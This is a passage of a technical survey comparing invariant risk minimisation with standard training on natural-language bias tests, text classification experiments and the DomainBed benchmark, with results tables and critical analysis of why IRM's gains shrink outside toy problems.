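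3. Classify the other examples as bias-aligned if the label with the highest score is correct, and as bias-misaligned if it is wrong. Discard an example if its two highest scores are not more than 0.5 apart.
4. Draw examples from the three subsets so that bias strength is 0.7 in one environment and 0.9 in the other.

Three invented sets of scores show how the thresholds work:

| Scores for contradiction, neutral and entailment | Distance from equal scores | Gap between top two | Outcome |
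|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.75 | Aligned if the label is contradiction, otherwise misaligned |
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Discarded |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Unbiased |

In the main experiments, Dranker and colleagues set only the bias strength, but prevalence also differed between the environments (0.68 and 0.96 for hypothesis bias, 0.42 and 0.62 for overlap bias). Neither the paper nor its supplement contains a test with MNLI's genres as training environments, although Grunenwald and colleagues attribute one to the study. Genre matters only in the overlap test, which uses a part of MNLI from genres absent from the training set.

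### Small gains on natural biases

The hypothesis-bias results are accuracies on SNLI. For overlap bias, Dranker and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, because overlap does not distinguish them. They report these results on MNLI as macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives both labels equal weight.

| Test subset | ERM, hypothesis bias | IRM, hypothesis bias | ERM, overlap bias | IRM, overlap bias |
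|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned | 97.4 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Unbiased | 84.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| Bias-misaligned | 62.6 | 65.1 | 62.7 | 64.1 |

For hypothesis bias, IRM gained 2.5 points on the misaligned examples but lost 6.0 on the aligned ones. On a test set containing both kinds, IRM would have the higher accuracy only if at least 71% of the examples were misaligned, which means a bias strength below about 0.29. The same calculation for the artificial tokens gives a threshold of 0.63. A moderate weakening of the token bias would therefore be enough for IRM to have the higher accuracy, whereas the natural bias would have to reverse.

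Each figure is an average over five runs with different random seeds, and the results varied considerably between runs. On misaligned examples, the standard deviation for hypothesis bias was 1.2 points with ERM and 2.3 with IRM, so IRM's lead was slightly more than twice its standard error. For overlap bias, the standard deviations were 2.0 and 3.9, and the lead of 1.5 points was smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The lead with artificial tokens was about six times its standard error.

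The average for overlap bias also combines opposite effects on the two labels. On misaligned entailment pairs, which share few words, accuracy rose from 49.0% with ERM to 59.7% with IRM, though IRM's standard deviation was almost 16 points. On misaligned non-entailment pairs, which share many words, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 77.8%. IRM thus seems to have slightly increased the well-known error of treating shared words as a sign of entailment.

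Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, used a similar set-up with 100,000 SNLI examples and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They put all the aligned examples in one environment and all the misaligned ones in the other, which is the largest possible difference in bias strength. On misaligned examples, ERM scored 52.6% and IRM 56.9%. On their version of Colored MNIST, with environments built in the same way, ERM scored 21.7% and IRM 75.2%. IRM's advantage again shrank from more than 50 points on Colored MNIST to about four on SNLI. Some of IRM's gain in both tests may come from reweighting instead of the penalty. Their stated objective counts each environment equally whatever its size, which would give a misaligned SNLI example about four times the weight of an aligned one.

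### No gain on two outside test sets

Dranker and colleagues also tested their models on two datasets that other researchers had built to expose these biases. One was HANS, which McCoy and colleagues generated from sentence templates. In every HANS pair, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, but in half of them it does not entail the hypothesis. An example is "The doctors visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctors". The non-entailment pairs contain three kinds of overlap, and both methods got nearly all of them wrong:

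| Overlap in non-entailment pairs | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Same words in any order | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 5.8% | 1.8% |

The other dataset was Revised Premises, from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). It keeps a hypothesis but changes the premise so that the label changes, which means the hypothesis alone doesn't predict the label. ERM scored 58.6% and IRM 59.2%, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

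Dranker and colleagues suggest that the biases in these datasets differ from those in their own environments, and that IRM does not generalise to biases it was not trained against. The results by label offer a simpler explanation for HANS, whose difficult pairs have high overlap and no entailment. IRM had already done worse than ERM on such pairs in MNLI.

HANS also measures more than overlap bias. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared it with MNLI pairs in which the premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. On non-entailment examples, BERT scored 82.5% on these MNLI pairs but 12.9% on HANS. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS requires understanding constructions, such as certain passives, that are rare in MNLI. A training method that only reweights MNLI examples is unlikely to teach them.

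### Why the advantage shrinks

Dranker and colleagues attribute the small gap to how well the shortcut predicts the label compared with the task signal. In the toy version, the extra letter is right 85% of the time and the comparison of letters 75%. When the two disagree, the extra letter is right 65% of the time, so a model that minimises training error should always follow it, which is why ERM scored zero. They added the label noise to make the extra letter the better predictor, since without the noise the task signal would have predicted the label better.

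In SNLI with artificial tokens, the order is reversed. A model that ignores the tokens is right about 90% of the time, and a model that uses only the tokens is right about 80% of the time. ERM therefore gains much less from relying on the shortcut, and IRM has less to correct. Similarly, when Choe and colleagues removed the label noise from Colored MNIST, ERM did slightly better than IRMv1.

Average accuracy is only a rough guide, however. Some pairs are probably much harder than others, and on those the token is probably the better evidence. If BERT's confidence were the same for every pair, the best strategy with these figures would be to ignore the token whenever it disagreed with the sentences, and ERM would have lost nothing in the last column of the table, but it lost almost ten points. Differences in difficulty would also explain why ERM did better than the reference model when the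 token was right in 80% of cases.

Networks can also prefer a shortcut that predicts less well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They trained an image network on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the label. When the circle was four times as large, the network relied on it too much even though the square was the better predictor. Nagarajan and colleagues and *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) both find that this can happen even when the task signal determines the label perfectly. A strong task signal therefore reduces the benefit of relying on a shortcut but does not prevent networks from doing so.

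The explanation fits the step from the toy to the tokens better than the one from the tokens to the natural bias. Under hypothesis bias, ERM's accuracy was 35 points lower on misaligned than on aligned examples, compared with about 18 points for the tokens if the trend in the table is extended. Harder examples account for part of the larger drop, but the drop is not evidence that ERM relied less on the natural bias than on the tokens. IRM still recovered fewer points, so something else must have limited it.

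One possible explanation is the number of shortcuts. Hypothesis bias combines several clues, including negation, sentence length and many individual words, and there were only two environments. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM needs more environments than there are shortcuts. BERT is far from linear, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but two environments may well have been too few to show that all these clues were unstable.

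### Bias prevalence, bias strength and data size

In further experiments, Dranker and colleagues varied one property of the training data at a time and measured performance on misaligned examples.

**Prevalence.** They kept bias strength at 0.7 and 0.9 and varied prevalence, the share of examples that contained the shortcut, from 10% to 100% for the tokens and over a narrower range for the natural biases. IRM improved as prevalence rose, but with tokens it overtook ERM only at high prevalence. They attribute the improvement to the additional biased examples, which give the penalty more evidence that the shortcut is unstable. The form of the penalty supports this. It squares a gradient averaged over all examples in an environment, so if the unbiased examples contribute nothing to that gradient, halving the prevalence halves the gradient and cuts the penalty to a quarter.

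**Strength.** ERM got worse as the bias strengths in the two environments were raised together, from 0.5 and 0.7 up to 0.8 and 1.0. IRM's performance stayed roughly constant when the bias came from tokens and fell more slowly than ERM's when the biases were natural, so its advantage over ERM grew.

**Data size.** When tokens carried the bias, IRM matched or beat ERM at every size from 25,000 to 500,000 examples, though its results were less stable on small datasets. With natural biases, ERM did better on small datasets. IRM did better at several of the larger sizes for hypothesis bias, but only at the largest size, about 150,000 examples, for overlap bias.

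These properties are hard to separate in natural data. To reach a given prevalence and strength, Dranker and colleagues had to discard many examples, which left about 134,000 for hypothesis bias and 87,000 for overlap bias in the prevalence experiments. IRM does worse on small datasets, so some of its failures there may be due to dataset size.

Some IRM runs on natural biases scored near chance even on the training data. Dranker and colleagues describe this as a collapse to a representation that carries no information, much like the constant output on Colored MNIST under a heavy penalty. They used a penalty weight of 10,000 after the first pass through the data, and they call tuning this weight an open problem. A developer could detect and discard the collapsed runs without out-of-distribution data, because their training accuracy is also low. Dranker and colleagues kept them in their results.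 Most of the other runs beat ERM when the bias was prevalent or strong. The experiments therefore show that IRM training is unreliable and that the gain is modest when it works.

### The argument for naturalistic tests

Dranker and colleagues call for "a more naturalistic characterization" of the problems that IRM and similar methods are supposed to solve. Their argument can take this form:

1. On the toy problem, ERM relies entirely on the shortcut and IRM ignores it.
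2. On real sentences with a pretrained model, ERM relies on it only partly, IRM does not fully ignore it, and the difference between them is small and unstable.
3. The difference depends on the strength and prevalence of the bias, the amount of data and the reliability of the task signal. The toy problem sets most of these in IRM's favour.
4. Developers want to reduce bias in models that work with natural data.
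5. Researchers should therefore describe and test these methods under conditions like those of natural data.

The toy result is clear, and Huang and colleagues' experiment supports the finding of a small difference on real sentences. But both studies use one task and closely related models. Both biases also originate in crowdsourcing. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any crowdsourced NLI dataset would have too few counterexamples to the overlap rule, so a different NLI dataset might not be a very independent test. The choice of model also matters, because a better pretrained model may rely less on the shortcut to begin with, which would change how much IRM can improve it. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large, a larger successor of BERT, got 56.2% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS right with standard training.

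The third version of the task is also partly artificial. Its sentences and biases occurred naturally, but Dranker and colleagues built the environments using a model of the very bias they wanted to remove, and gave them clearly different bias strengths. A developer with data from several websites would not have this help. IRM gained little even with it, which strengthens the case against IRM, although the small number of environments may have limited its performance.

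Noisy labels in the misaligned subset are a more serious difficulty. Five annotators labelled each pair in the SNLI test set, and only three of them chose the majority label in 31% of misaligned examples, compared with 11% of aligned ones. The sorting procedure partly causes this. If a worker's hypothesis looks like a contradiction and someone has wrongly labelled it "entailment", the biased model's confident answer disagrees with the label, and the pair goes into the misaligned subset. Even a model that understood every sentence would lose points on such pairs for answering correctly. There was no reference model for the natural biases, so nobody knows how close IRM's 65.1% is to the best possible score.

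The same noise may have weakened IRM in training, because IRM assumes that the task signal is equally reliable in both environments. The environment with a bias strength of 0.7 had about twice the share of misaligned examples that the other had. If the training labels are like the test labels, about 18% of its examples would be such three-to-two decisions, compared with 13% in the other environment. This gap is small compared with the difference in bias strength, so it probably explains only part of the result.

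The move from artificial tokens to natural biases also changed what an ideal model should do. A good model ignores an artificial token, which has no meaning, but it cannot ignore negation, which often determines whether one sentence contradicts another. Joshi and colleagues call such features necessary but not sufficient. When they removed information about word overlap from a trained model's representation, its accuracy dropped sharply, whereas removing information about an artificial punctuation mark had little effect. IRM lets a model use "not" in any combination of words whose relation to the label is stable. But learning how negation interacts with the rest of a sentence is much harder than learning to ignore a token.

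The three versions therefore differed in more than realism. The type of network, the label noise, the number of clues and their role in the task also changed, and a synthetic problem can include most of these complications. The study did not run a more direct test of the explanation, which would be to flip SNLI labels until the tokens predicted them better than the sentences did and see whether the large gap returned. Its results show that success on a toy problem with a deliberately weakened task signal is a poor guide to the size of the benefit elsewhere, but not that synthetic tests in general misjudge IRM.

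A natural dataset would not necessarily be a better test of the methods either. Dranker and colleagues could measure reliance on the shortcut because they had sorted the test examples by whether the shortcut was right. A natural test set without such sorting may contain too few misaligned examples to lower a biased model's score.

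## Later text experiments with injected and natural biases

In 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues found much larger gains from IRM than Dranker and colleagues had. When the shortcut reversed at test time, IRM outperformed ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut they tested, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. Dranker and colleagues had found a gain of about four points with artificial tokens and less with natural biases. Both groups applied IRMv1 to text with pretrained models from the BERT family.

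### Nine combinations of dataset and shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues used three datasets: Amazon book reviews that a model has to classify as helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics, and plot descriptions of thrillers and romances. They passed each text through a frozen DistilBERT and averaged its output into 768 numbers. They trained only a linear layer on top, so ERM and IRM had the same features and the same trainable weights.

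They created shortcuts by the three processes described at the start:

- **Effect of the label.** They flipped 20% of the labels, then inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before every "the", "of" and similar word. The inserted word matched the flipped label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, and it always pointed to a wrong label at test time.
- **Common cause.** A hidden variable changed some of the training labels. The inserted word indicated the value of this variable, with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other. At test time it was always wrong.
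- **Selection.** They inserted nothing, but chose texts so that an existing feature pointed to the right label in 70% or 90% of training examples and in none of the test examples. The feature was the star rating for book reviews and length for the other texts.

These are the OOD accuracies, in per cent:

| Process | Reviews, ERM | Reviews, IRM | News, ERM | News, IRM | Plots, ERM | Plots, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
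| Effect of the label | 11.7 | 67.2 | 41.7 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Common cause | 50.1 | 63.8 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 | 72.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

On in-distribution data, where the shortcut still worked, ERM was ahead in all nine cases, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight, λ = 100, by accuracy on OOD data. This way of choosing favours IRM, but most results changed little between λ = 50 and λ = 125.

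The common-cause results are the least reliable. In the search for λ, ERM beat every version of IRM under this process, on all three datasets and at all four levels of label noise, although Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRM consistently did better. On the news dataset, ERM scored between 78% and 88% in the search but 24.4% in the main results, so the two tests must have differed in some way.

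### How much of the gain comes from label noise

Dranker and colleagues had attributed the huge gap in their toy problem to label noise, but they did not check this by adding noise to real text. Grunenwald and colleagues' search for λ comes close to such a check, because it repeats the inserted-word experiment with different shares of flipped labels. These are the OOD accuracies with λ = 100 for IRM:

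| Labels flipped | Reviews, ERM | Reviews, IRM | News, ERM | News, IRM | Plots, ERM | Plots, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.2 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 73.3 | 51.6 | 68.5 |
| 10% | 24.8 | 67.1 | 64.5 | 78.2 | 35.0 | 71.6 |
| 20% | 11.2 | 67.2 | 41.0 | 80.2 | 14.9 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 6.1 | 67.2 | 30.9 | 80.5 | 7.5 | 73.8 |

As the noise increases, IRM's accuracy changes little while ERM's falls sharply. Reducing the noise from 25% to zero cuts IRM's lead from 61 points to 26 on reviews and from 66 to 17 on plots, and turns a 50-point lead on news into a 7-point deficit. More than half of IRM's advantage therefore depends on noise that the experimenters added.

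The remaining leads of 26 and 17 points are much larger than the four points that Dranker and colleagues found, probably because the task signal was weak even without added noise. IRM's accuracy of about 68% suggests that a linear layer on frozen features cannot predict helpfulness or genre very well, whereas fully trained BERT classifies about 90% of SNLI correctly. The advantage disappears for news articles, whose topics are easier to recognise.

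The common-cause results fit the same explanation. According to the description of the procedure, the hidden variable changes 30% of the training labels for news, 20% for reviews and 12.5% for plots. IRM's gains follow the same ranking, at 45.5, 13.7 and 6.9 points. Label noise may also explain the uneven results for selection. The main figures for reviews and news closely match the noise-free runs in the search, but those for plots match the runs with 20% noise. Without noise, IRM's lead on plots in the search was 16.5 points, against 49.2 in the main results.

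Choe and colleagues used the same design in an earlier text experiment. They took short film reviews labelled positive or negative, flipped 25% of the labels, and ended each review with a full stop or an exclamation mark that matched the label 80% or 90% of the time. When they reversed the punctuation so that it matched only 10% of the time, ERM scored 30.4% and IRM 61.4%. The same model trained with the noisy labels but without the added punctuation scored 61.5%. They used a simple classifier that averages word vectors, so the task signal was again weak.

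### Frozen features, built environments and full reversal

Freezing DistilBERT also helps IRM by keeping the training error well above zero, because a linear layer with 768 weights per output cannot memorise tens of thousands of noisy examples. Yoshida and Slavakis proved that the IRMv1 penalty becomes uninformative when a model fits its training data almost perfectly, which is a risk when all of BERT's weights can change. With frozen features, IRM only has to reweight existing features, a problem much closer to the linear ones for which it has guarantees. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the encoder to isolate the effect of the training objective and left fully trained language models to future work.

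The environments also favoured IRM because, as in toy problems, only the shortcut's relation to the label differed between them, the classes were balanced, and the task signal was equally reliable in both. This cannot explain the disagreement with the 2021 study, because Dranker and colleagues also used bias strengths of 0.7 and 0.9 in their token experiment, and their hardest test also reversed the shortcut completely. Label noise and frozen features are more likely explanations. Repetition of the inserted word may matter too. Dranker and colleagues put one token in front of each hypothesis, whereas a long review might contain dozens of copies of "moon", which would strongly affect the average of the output vectors.

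Testing with the bias fully reversed exaggerates IRM's advantage, but IRM can also be ahead when the bias is only weakened. In the selection test on book reviews, IRM was 17.7 points ahead when no examples were aligned with the bias and 5.5 points behind on in-distribution data. If 80% of the in-distribution examples were aligned, as in the pooled training data, IRM would be ahead whenever fewer than about 61% of examples were aligned. For the hypothesis bias in SNLI, the threshold was 29%. A modest weakening of the bias would therefore justify using IRM on the reviews but not on SNLI.

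### Gender in biographies

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a bias that they had not inserted, using *Bias in Bios*, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled by profession and gender. They trained a classifier to tell apart two professions, such as physician and nurse, where most biographies in one describe men and most in the other describe women. Gender was not a separate input, but names and pronouns usually reveal it.

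The association between gender and profession occurs naturally, but Grunenwald and colleagues set its strength by resampling the biographies. The person had the usual gender for the profession in 99% of biographies in one environment, 80% in the other and none at test time. They also flipped 25% of the training labels and raised λ to 1,000. Over ten pairs of professions, mean OOD accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM, and IRM beat ERM in every pair. For attorneys and paralegals, however, IRM scored only 47.1%, worse than guessing, so it probably still relied on gender.

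The gain was larger for professions with similar frozen features:

| Professions | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Five similar pairs, such as physician and nurse | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| Five dissimilar pairs, such as rapper and nurse | 58.4% | 85.3% |

When the text gives less evidence of the profession, gender is relatively more useful, and ERM relies on it more. The news articles and book reviews showed the same pattern. In a further test with six professions and a single random seed, ERM still got 70.6% right after the reversal, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue.

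The label noise here probably works differently from the noise in Colored MNIST, where the colour depends on the flipped label. If Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies before flipping the labels, as their description suggests, they tied gender to the true profession. Gender would then match the noisy label in 74.5% of examples in one environment and 65% in the other, while the true profession would match it in 75%. A model that could identify every profession from the text would therefore gain nothing from using gender. The noise may still make subtle professional vocabulary harder to learn, but measuring that effect would require a comparison with clean labels.

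### Actors' names in film reviews

The other less artificial test used names a pretrained model has already learned associations for. The data were film reviews labelled positive or negative. In 5% of the training reviews, a program replaced some of the actors' names with Morgan Freeman, associated in the experiment with positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, associated with negative ones. The name always agreed with the label in one environment and agreed 85% of the time in the other.

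| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three versions pooled | 73.9% | 70.4% |

IRM narrowed the spread between the best and worst conditions from 29.6 to 5.5 points, but its pooled accuracy was lower than ERM's. Reviews with a helpful name raised ERM's pooled score and partly hid its failures. With a lighter penalty (λ = 10), IRM's pooled accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above ERM's, but a misleading name still lowered its accuracy by 14.6 points on average, compared with 18.6 for ERM.

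Even with the heavy penalty, the names affected the model's predictions. A misleading name reduced accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews but increased it by 5.1 points on positive reviews, so the model had apparently reversed part of the association. The two effects average to a loss of only 4.9 points, which makes the model look more invariant than it is. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the two names have associations of unequal strength in DistilBERT, which a single penalty cannot remove at the same rate.

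The trade-off was less severe when the shortcut was more common. With names inserted in 25% of reviews, IRM at λ = 50 raised pooled accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and reduced the average accuracy drop caused by a misleading name from 29.1 to 11.5 points. This agrees with Dranker and colleagues' finding that IRM does better when bias prevalence is high.

### Toxic comments and a stable shortcut

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), Adragna, Creager and colleagues tested IRM on real comments without adding label noise. The task was to recognise toxic comments on news articles, and the shortcut was mention of a demographic group. In the original data, 28% of comments about Black people were labelled toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments. The researchers resampled the data to make this association much stronger, so that mention of the group agreed with the toxic label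 in 80% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% at test time. They trained a logistic regression on frozen sentence features.

| Group mentioned | ERM, ID | IRM, ID | ERM, OOD | IRM, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

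IRM gained five to ten points for three of the four groups. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model unaffected by the shortcut could reach about 80% accuracy, because a similar classifier scored 80.3% on comments that mention no group. They tuned both methods partly on OOD data, so a developer without such data might see smaller gains. IRM's accuracy was about 18 to 24 points lower out of distribution than in distribution, which suggests that it still relied heavily on group mentions.

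IRM also made error rates more equal between comments that mention a group and comments with the same label that don't. For Black people, the average difference fell from 49.6 to 29.8 points. This measure of equalised odds improved for all four groups, though by only two points for the neurodiverse group. The difference in how often the model called comments toxic, regardless of the true label, did not improve for every group and rose from 2.3 to 4.3 points for LGBTQ comments.

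To find out what IRM used instead, Adragna and colleagues represented each comment as either the sum or the average of its word vectors. The two point in the same direction, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. They also added an input indicating whether the comment mentioned the group. IRM scored 62.3% out of distribution with sums but 50% with averages, no better than guessing. They concluded that the stable feature was probably comment length, which predicts toxicity in this dataset but does not cause it. Comment length might be of little use on a platform with a tight length limit.

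The experiment does not fully isolate length, because summing also makes all the text features larger. In a regularised model, small averages might have too little influence beside an explicit indicator of 0 or 1, even if they contain useful information about the words. With averages, ERM scored 85.1% in distribution and 12.0% out of distribution, which is almost what the indicator alone would give, so the model seems not to have used the text.

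If IRM did rely on length, it behaved as designed, because nothing in the environments showed length to be unreliable. In the selection tests by Grunenwald and colleagues, length was the shortcut for news and plots. Its relation to the label differed between environments, and IRM relied on it less than ERM did. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats length as spurious from the start. It reports that ordinary reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, gave markedly lower scores to longer answers in mathematics. Its proposed method kept average scores nearly constant across lengths. Whether a correlation counts as spurious therefore depends partly on what the designer already suspects.

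### Environments inferred from mistakes

When the data come without useful environments, a method can try to construct them. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, train an ordinary model, keep it fixed, and divide the training examples into the two environments that maximise its IRM penalty. They then train a new model on those environments. They prove that if the first model uses only the shortcut, the division that most violates invariance puts all the aligned examples in one environment and all the misaligned ones in the other.

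On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 68.4% with inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones. But when Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise below 10%, ERM learned mostly shape and did well. Its mistakes no longer revealed the colour bias, so the inferred environments were of little use. In a toxicity test without constructed environments, combining environment inference with Group DRO improved accuracy on the worst group.

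### Websites and languages as environments

Text comes from different sources, which could serve as environments. In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) continued training DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which learn by predicting missing words. They gave each environment its own output layer and averaged the layers' predictions. Training alternated between environments, and each environment's data updated only the shared network and that environment's output layer.

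In a controlled test, one environment contained ordinary Wikipedia text and the other contained text with the gendered words swapped, such as "he" for "she". The table gives DistilBERT's gender bias on a scale where zero means no preference between the male and female word:

| Size of swapped environment | Standard training | All output layers updated together | Invariant training |
|---|---|---|---|
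| A quarter of the ordinary one | 0.372 | 0.322 | 0.309 |
| Equal | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.309 |

Peyrard and colleagues conclude that their method removes the need to balance the data exactly, but taking turns already gives both environments equal weight. The version in the middle column takes turns without making the output layers compete. It achieved most of the same reduction at the smaller size but much less of it at half the size, so rebalancing may be only part of the explanation.

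The benefits were smaller with natural environments. Peyrard and colleagues trained on 11 sources from the Pile, a large text collection, including Wikipedia, legal texts and YouTube subtitles, and tested on sources not used in training. For DistilBERT, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts words, fell from 31.5 to 30.3 on the new sources and from 26.0 to 20.3 on the familiar ones. A method that discards unstable correlations should do worse on familiar sources, so part of the improvement probably has another cause. The average score on a standard set of language tasks rose only from 72.1 to 72.5.

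Peyrard and colleagues infer that the Pile's sources are not the best environments for those tasks, and argue that the division into environments should reflect assumptions about how the data arose. Sources that differ too obviously might also be a problem. When the researchers used English and Farsi as two environments, predictions improved in both languages, and they suggest that the network may have learned to recognise the language and treat each one separately. If a network did the same with websites, it could keep a different shortcut for each.

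Zhou and colleagues suggest a partial check that measures how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. The check uses the features of a preliminary ERM model. In their Colored MNIST runs, this variation fell during IRM training while OOD accuracy improved, so a low value on IRM's own features could mean either that the environments were too alike or that training had already suppressed the shortcut.

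## Standardised comparisons across many datasets

The text experiments used different data, networks and tuning, so their results are hard to compare. A standardised benchmark runs many methods on many datasets under the same rules. In results from 2020 and 2021 on the two best-known such benchmarks, DomainBed and WILDS, methods designed for distribution shift rarely did better than ERM. A few methods showed larger gains on a 2026 benchmark that uses video, sound and other kinds of data.

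### The DomainBed protocol

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released the first version of DomainBed in July 2020, with seven image datasets and nine methods. The version published in 2021 has more methods, but all the DomainBed scores below come from the first.

Each dataset consists of several domains. PACS, for example, contains art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. DomainBed holds out one domain for testing, trains on the others, and repeats this for every domain. For each method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total, so their error bars also reflect chance in the hyperparameter search.

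Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used a stronger training setup than most earlier studies. For the five datasets of natural images and drawings, they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a larger image network than the usual ResNet-18, and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training pictures. With this setup, plain ERM beat the best published result on all four datasets where they made the comparison. On PACS it scored 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier method. They note that this does not refute the earlier work, because the other methods might gain just as much from a better network. To test this, they trained all nine methods with the same setup.

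### Three rules for choosing a model

The random search produces 20 networks for each method, and the experimenter has to pick one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for doing so. Suppose the test domain is the sketches in PACS:

- **Training-domain validation.** Set aside a fifth of the paintings, cartoons and photographs, and pick the network with the highest accuracy on them. This rule assumes that sketches resemble the training domains.
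- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.** For each hyperparameter setting, train three networks, each without one of the training domains, and test each network on the domain it missed. Pick the setting with the best average and retrain on all three domains. This rule assumes that all the domains, including the sketches, are random draws from one population of domains.
- **Oracle selection.** Pick the network with the highest accuracy on a set-aside part of the sketches. DomainBed allows only one check per hyperparameter setting, after training has finished, because unlimited access would amount to training on the test domain.

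A developer who has no labelled sketches cannot use oracle selection, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods. It does show whether the search produced a good network that the other rules failed to pick. These are the average accuracies over all test domains, in per cent:

| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
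|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Reliability of colour | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | Source collection of the photographs | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS | Style of picture | 85.7 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 47.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
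| DomainNet | Style of picture | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

ERM and IRM tie on Colored MNIST under training-domain validation, but IRM leads by almost 12 points under oracle selection. The same change in selection method turns ERM's one-point lead in the overall ranking into a 0.3-point lead for IRM.

Each overall difference between ERM and IRM depends heavily on one dataset. With oracle selection, IRM leads overall, but without Colored MNIST it averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. Under training-domain validation, most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, where its results also varied a lot between repetitions.

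No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. The largest lead was 0.9 points, under cross-validation, by MMD, which matches feature distributions using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. That lead came from Colored MNIST, and on the other six datasets together MMD did slightly worse than ERM. Under training-domain validation, CORAL had the highest average, 67.2%.

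Cross-validation gave lower averages than training-domain validation for all nine methods. For ERM, the average fell from 67.0% to 63.8%, and Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so with one held out for testing and another for validation, each network trains on a single domain. IRM then has no second environment to compare, so its scores here are little evidence of how it would perform with two.

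### How an average hides the reversed domain

DomainBed's 52% on Colored MNIST looks like guessing, but it is an average of very different scores. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, reran the methods and reported the accuracy on each domain:

| How often colour matches the label in the test domain | ERM, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
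|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 61.9% | 73.0% |
| 80% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 26.5% | 51.0% |

When the 10% domain is the test domain, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. A network that uses colour therefore scores highest on data set aside from the training domains, whatever method trained it. If the search produced an IRM network that ignored colour, it would be discarded under this selection rule. When one of the other domains is the test domain, the training data include the 10% domain, where the relationship between colour and label is reversed. Colour is right only about half the time in the pooled data, and even networks trained with ERM rely mostly on shape.

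Even with oracle selection, IRM scored only 51.0% on the reversed domain in this study, no better than always giving the same answer. It must have scored at least 60% on that domain in DomainBed, where it averaged 70.2% over three domains, if its scores on the other two stayed below the 75% limit for predicting from shape. Salaudeen and Koyejo used default settings for the existing methods, so IRM may have scored lower in their study because it was tuned less.

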